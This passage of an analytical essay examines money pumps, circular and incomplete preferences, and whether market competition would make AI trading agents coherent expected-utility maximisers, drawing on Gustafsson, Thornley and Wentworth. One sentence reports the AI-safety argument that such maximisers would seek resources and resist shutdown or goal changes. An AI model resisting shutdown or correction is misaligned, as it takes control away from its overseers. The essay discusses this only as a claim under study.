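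That slightly overstates the assumption. An agent that satisfies the principle can use its memory to predict the next offer, but it can't turn down A merely because it once held A and gave it up, since Gustafsson regards the lost opportunity as a sunk cost. A trading agent with the lesson in its prompt may turn down A merely because it gave A up before, whether or not that is rational.

### What a patch can block

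Suppose the developers add a trade check that stops the agent from buying back a token within 24 hours of selling it. Without the check, an agent that makes one swap every five minutes loses about 99.9% of its money to fees in a day. With the check, it can make only two swaps a day. After 21 days and 42 swaps, it still has

$$0.977^{42} \approx 0.38$$

of its money. The patch has saved a lot, but the agent is going round the same cycle.

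A stronger patch gives each token a fixed score and rejects any swap into a token that doesn't score higher than the one sold. If A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1, the check rejects the swap from A to C. This blocks every cycle, whatever the model's preferences, because each approved swap raises the score and a cycle would have to return to the score it started with. The trade checks in DX Terminal Pro couldn't have done this because they didn't rank the tokens.

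Even with the stronger patch, an agent that holds C will refuse a direct swap to A, because the model prefers C. But it will accept a swap to B and then another to A. It pays two fees for what it could have had for one, so its series of trades is dominated. The developers could fix this by letting the scores determine the trades, but then the model's preferences would play no part.

The developers also have to decide which ranking to impose. The rankings A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B each keep two of the model's three preferences and drop one. The fees are the same at every step of the cycle, so the losses are no reason to choose one ranking over another, and the consistent aim comes from the developers.

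Gustafsson objects that letting agents bind themselves in advance to escape a money pump adds an option that wasn't part of the original decision problem. A trade check also changes the problem, because it removes an option before the agent faces the choice, but it leaves the model's preferences unchanged. Retraining could change those preferences. If an agent has to revise its preferences to escape, Gustafsson counts that as "a victory for money-pump arguments", because the original preferences still look irrational.

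### Markets and committees without one ranking

If neither memory nor a patch changes its preferences, an agent with circular preferences keeps them and gets poorer. The market then makes fewer dominated trades, weighted by capital, provided the money it loses goes to agents without circular preferences.

A market full of coherent agents can still lack a consistent ranking of its own. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, explains why in *Why Subagents?* (2019). The distribution of wealth among traders works as a hidden variable, so what the market as a whole chooses depends on how it got there. Take a small fleet of two coherent agents, one that always keeps 80% of its money in ETH and one that keeps 20%. When they are equally rich, the fleet holds half its money in ETH. If a run of bets leaves the first agent with 80% of the money, the fleet's share of ETH becomes

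$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%,$$

even if prices are back where they started. No single ranking of portfolios at given prices explains both holdings.

Wentworth shows that the same thing can happen inside one system. He imagines a committee that changes its pizza order only by unanimous agreement. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can drain money from it by offering swaps, yet no utility function over toppings describes it. He argues that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, can be modelled as such a committee. A trading agent has much the same structure if its model looks for returns and its risk check can veto trades.

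The table shows where each change makes a difference for the circular agent.

| Change | Model | Model with memory | Whole agent, including trade checks | Market, weighted by capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson about the cycle | Same | More coherent while the lesson is in the prompt | More coherent for the same period | Slightly fewer sure losses |
| 24-hour block | Same | Same | Same cycle, but slower | Fewer sure losses wherever operators install it |
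| Check based on fixed scores | Same | Same | No cycles, though some wasted fees | Fewer sure losses wherever operators install it |
| Loss of capital | Same | Same | Same | Fewer sure losses if the money goes to agents that don't cycle |

### Pumping an agent that looks ahead

So far the agent has judged each swap as if it were the last, but an agent that knows all the coming offers can do better. Suppose it holds A and expects three offers in order: to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for $A^-$, where $A^-$ is A minus a small fee. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers $A^-$ to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with $A^-$. It prefers C, so it would turn that offer down. Knowing this, it accepts the first offer and keeps C. This reasoning from the last choice back to the first, called backward induction, protects the agent from the standard money pump.

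Gustafsson constructs another series that backward induction doesn't stop. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any of these offers ends the series:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would take C at the third offer, so it would be choosing between B and C at the second, and it would take B. At the first, it is choosing between $A^-$ and B, so it pays the fee to keep a token it already had, without making a single swap. Neither the stored lesson nor the 24-hour block would help, since both concern buying back a token after selling it. The score check would work, because $A^-$ is worth less than A. In an extended version of the series, the agent pays more than $1 million up front.

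It's unclear whether anyone on-chain would make such offers. An exchange pool quotes prices for swaps but doesn't arrange the swaps in a series designed for one agent. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a different pump that also works against agents that look ahead, but only if the exploiter is persistent. The paper also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

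Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on exploitation being likely. He assumes that if preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. The competition argument works only if those effects occur, because only actual losses reduce an agent's balance. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, an agent with circular preferences could trade for years without meeting anyone who exploits it.

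### The case for a coherent whole

The competition argument looks strongest when applied to the whole agent, because competitors trade against the model, memory and trade checks together. They can't profit from an inconsistency inside the model if the checks stop it from reaching the market. For example, the circular agent would lose fees indefinitely without the score check, which stops it at A after at most two fees.

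Developers also have good reason to build such a check. They can look for cycles by offering the model every pair of tokens at fixed prices and recording which token it chooses. That takes minutes and requires neither a forecast nor a long trading record. They can block circular preferences without understanding why the model has them. A developer who leaves a cycle in place risks having a competitor find it first, because anyone can study the agent's trades on the public ledger.

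I find this persuasive for sure losses that developers can recognise. It makes the whole agent harder to exploit, even if its model is incoherent. But it depends on developers foreseeing the problem and choosing a ranking, so the resulting coherence is evidence about their aims more than about the AI's.

### Avoiding sure losses without complete preferences

A system that never accepts a sure loss still might not maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems cited by writers on AI safety don't prove that it must. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. None of this concerns dominated choices, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The complete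 class theorem does cover such choices, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.

Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two wallets with $100 each, adding a dollar to one will make it prefer that one. But an agent that cares about both return and safety, with no fixed exchange rate between them, may have no preference between a risky position and a safe one, even after a dollar is added to the risky one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because utilities are numbers,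 and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to leave it open to exploitation. Say the agent holds A and has no preference between A and B, or between B and $A^-$, a worse version of A. It might swap A for B, then B for $A^-$, and end up with less than it started with. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent refuses $A^-$ and keeps B. By its own standards it loses nothing by refusing, because it never preferred $A^-$ to B.

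The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. It will move on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires C, which must then be no worse than A. C can't be worse than B, because then it would also be worse than A.

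The circular agent doesn't meet the first condition. Once it has swapped A for C, it has turned down A, so the rule stops it from taking B, which it likes less than A. This ends the cycle after one swap, but only by overriding the agent's preference for B over C.

An on-chain agent would also have trouble with the second condition. Suppose it declines a token at $1 and the price doubles. It can now keep its cash or buy at $2. Both are worse than having bought at $1, so the condition, read literally, forbids both. A workable version would compare the options as they looked when the agent chose, which requires a record of what it turned down and what it knew. Thornley points out that when an agent doesn't know which trades are coming, a bad sequence of trades may reflect its ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

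### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a small theorem of his own. Let $P(x, y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from $x$ to $y$, and suppose that no loop of moves ever collects a positive total from it. Then

$$P(x,y) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ P(y,z) > 0 \quad \text{imply} \quad P(z,x) < 0.$$

If the last payment were zero or more, going from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$ would collect money. Thornley accepts the theorem but replies that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't establish expected utility maximization. The commenter noted that the theorem also assumes the agent's payments don't change over time. Memory can break this assumption, because an agent that has stored a lesson may refuse a payment it made yesterday.

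Gustafsson tries to show that preferential gaps are irrational too. He agrees that the simple money pump doesn't force the agent to lose, so he builds a longer one in which an agent with gaps that takes sensible precautions pays at the first step. The argument depends on Decision-Tree Separability, which Thornley's rule violates by making later choices depend on earlier refusals. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required this policy, but doubts that deviating would be irrational. That reply is less effective against Thornley's claim about AI, because an agent can follow the rule and avoid the loss even if rationality doesn't require it to.

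*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and a colleague, is the most relevant reply for developers. It retracts Wentworth's earlier conclusion and argues that a system with incomplete preferences can do better by committing in advance to more complete ones. Its example again uses pizza toppings, but the same scores fit three trading positions.

| Position | Return score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
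| Weak | 1 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 3 |
| Aggressive | 3 | 1 |

Suppose an agent scores each position on return and safety, and swaps only when neither score falls. It won't swap a weak position for an aggressive one, because safety falls, or an aggressive position for a balanced one, because return falls. If nobody offers a direct swap from weak to balanced, an agent in the weak position stays there, although the balanced position is better on both scores.

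Suppose 100 agents are in the weak position and 100 are in the aggressive one. Twenty of the weak agents get an offer to move to aggressive, and 40 of the aggressive agents get an offer to move to balanced. Before trading starts, their developers commit them to accept every offer to move to aggressive and a random half of the offers to move to balanced. Twenty agents enter the aggressive position and 20 leave it, so there are 20 fewer weak agents and 20 more balanced ones. The average of both scores therefore rises, ignoring fees.

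The example needs a planner who looks ahead before trading and an agent that doesn't look ahead while trading. Wentworth and his colleague say this combination is realistic when a designer sets the preferences, and it describes developers and their trading agents fairly well. But the planner has to know how often each offer will come. If 10 agents in the aggressive position get an offer instead of 40, about five leave while 20 enter, and the fleet ends up riskier than intended. An agent that looked ahead could also take an aggressive position to reach a balanced one, without committing to a complete ranking. The essay names differing beliefs and changing values as further difficulties.

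The disagreement is about whether competition penalizes missed gains as well as losses. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition explains why others can't drain resources from a successful system, but that it provides no similarly strong reason for the system to avoid path dependence. The other speaker expects capable AI systems to take free gains.

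For on-chain agents, I think the first speaker has the better case for now, because losses start most of the adaptation. An agent that trades in a cycle pays fees that a developer can add up. An agent stuck in a weak position makes no trade and pays no fee, so its memory loop has nothing to review. A rival that takes the missed gain does grow faster and ends up with a larger share of the capital, but this happens slowly if the gain is small.

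### From a loss to a lasting change

Premise 2 of the competition argument, that losses cause change, is the easiest to satisfy, since a trading loss reduces an agent's capital even if nobody notices.

Premise 3, that the change is toward coherence, is much weaker. A lesson that makes an agent more cautious can leave its circular preferences intact and only make it act on them less often. Lessons like Qwen3-Max's can even add an inconsistency. A patch can also remove sure losses without making any preference more consistent. In the extreme case, it could block every exploiter by forbidding all trades.

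Capital flows are the least reliable guide to an agent's coherence. An agent can attract money through luck, large risks in a rising market, or good publicity. An agent with circular preferences can also outgrow a coherent agent that sizes its bets badly.

Premise 4 is that the change lasts and spreads. Patches come closest to satisfying it, because a lesson usually stays with one agent and new launches of old software can undo a shift of capital.

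A combination of channels could satisfy all three premises. Developers could respond to the fees from a cycle by adding a score check to a framework, and operators could then install it across thousands of agents. This could plausibly reduce sure losses, but it depends on a series of deliberate choices by people. It therefore gives much less support to the idea that competition would produce a consistent AI without anyone designing it.

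### Testing whether coherence carries over to other tasks

The competition argument matters to AI safety mainly because writers typically go on to argue, as Thornley describes, that expected-utility maximisers would seek resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Consistent trading falls far short of showing that an agent maximises expected utility in general. An agent could rank twelve tokens consistently and still have circular preferences among job offers, because a table of token scores contains nothing about jobs.

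A researcher could test for transfer by counting cycles in an unfamiliar kind of choice. Ten job offers make 45 pairs, and the model would choose one offer from each. If offer $i$ wins $w_i$ of its nine comparisons, the number of circular sets of three is

$$\binom{10}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

A perfectly consistent model scores zero out of 120, and one that chooses at random averages 30. Randomness in the model's answers would cause some cycles. A model with a consistent ranking that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would show about 11 cycles on average. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would reduce that to about one, assuming the errors are independent.

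The researcher would also have to decide beforehand which options count as the same. Otherwise, someone could explain away any cycle by saying that a job offered on Monday differs from the same job offered on Tuesday. Gustafsson deals with this by treating two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other.

For an agent with fixed weights, the informative versions of the test keep either its memory, its trade checks or its prompt changes, remove the other two, and look for fewer cycles than before the losses. The obvious version removes all three, which leaves only the model that started trading, so any difference must be noise.

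| What the researcher keeps | What fewer cycles would suggest |
|---|---|
| Stored lessons | The lessons help with choices outside trading |
| The revised prompt, without trade checks | The new wording makes the model more consistent in general |
| Only the new weights, after retraining on trade records | Training changed the model's preferences beyond trading |

Retraining needs a further comparison, because any extra training might make a model more consistent. A second copy could be trained on the same number of records with the losing cycles left out. If both copies became more consistent by the same amount, the losses wouldn't explain the improvement.

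A model whose preferences contain no cycles within any task might still not have one stable goal. Suppose an agent will pay $20 in trading to reduce its chance of losing $1,000 by one percentage point, but only $2 for the same protection when it arranges shipping. Its choices could be consistent within each task but imply different attitudes to risk. Someone who dealt with the agent in both roles might buy the protection from it at a low price in shipping and sell it back at a higher price in trading. A competitor on a token exchange sees only the trading, so competition there doesn't push the agent to make its attitudes to risk consistent across the two tasks.
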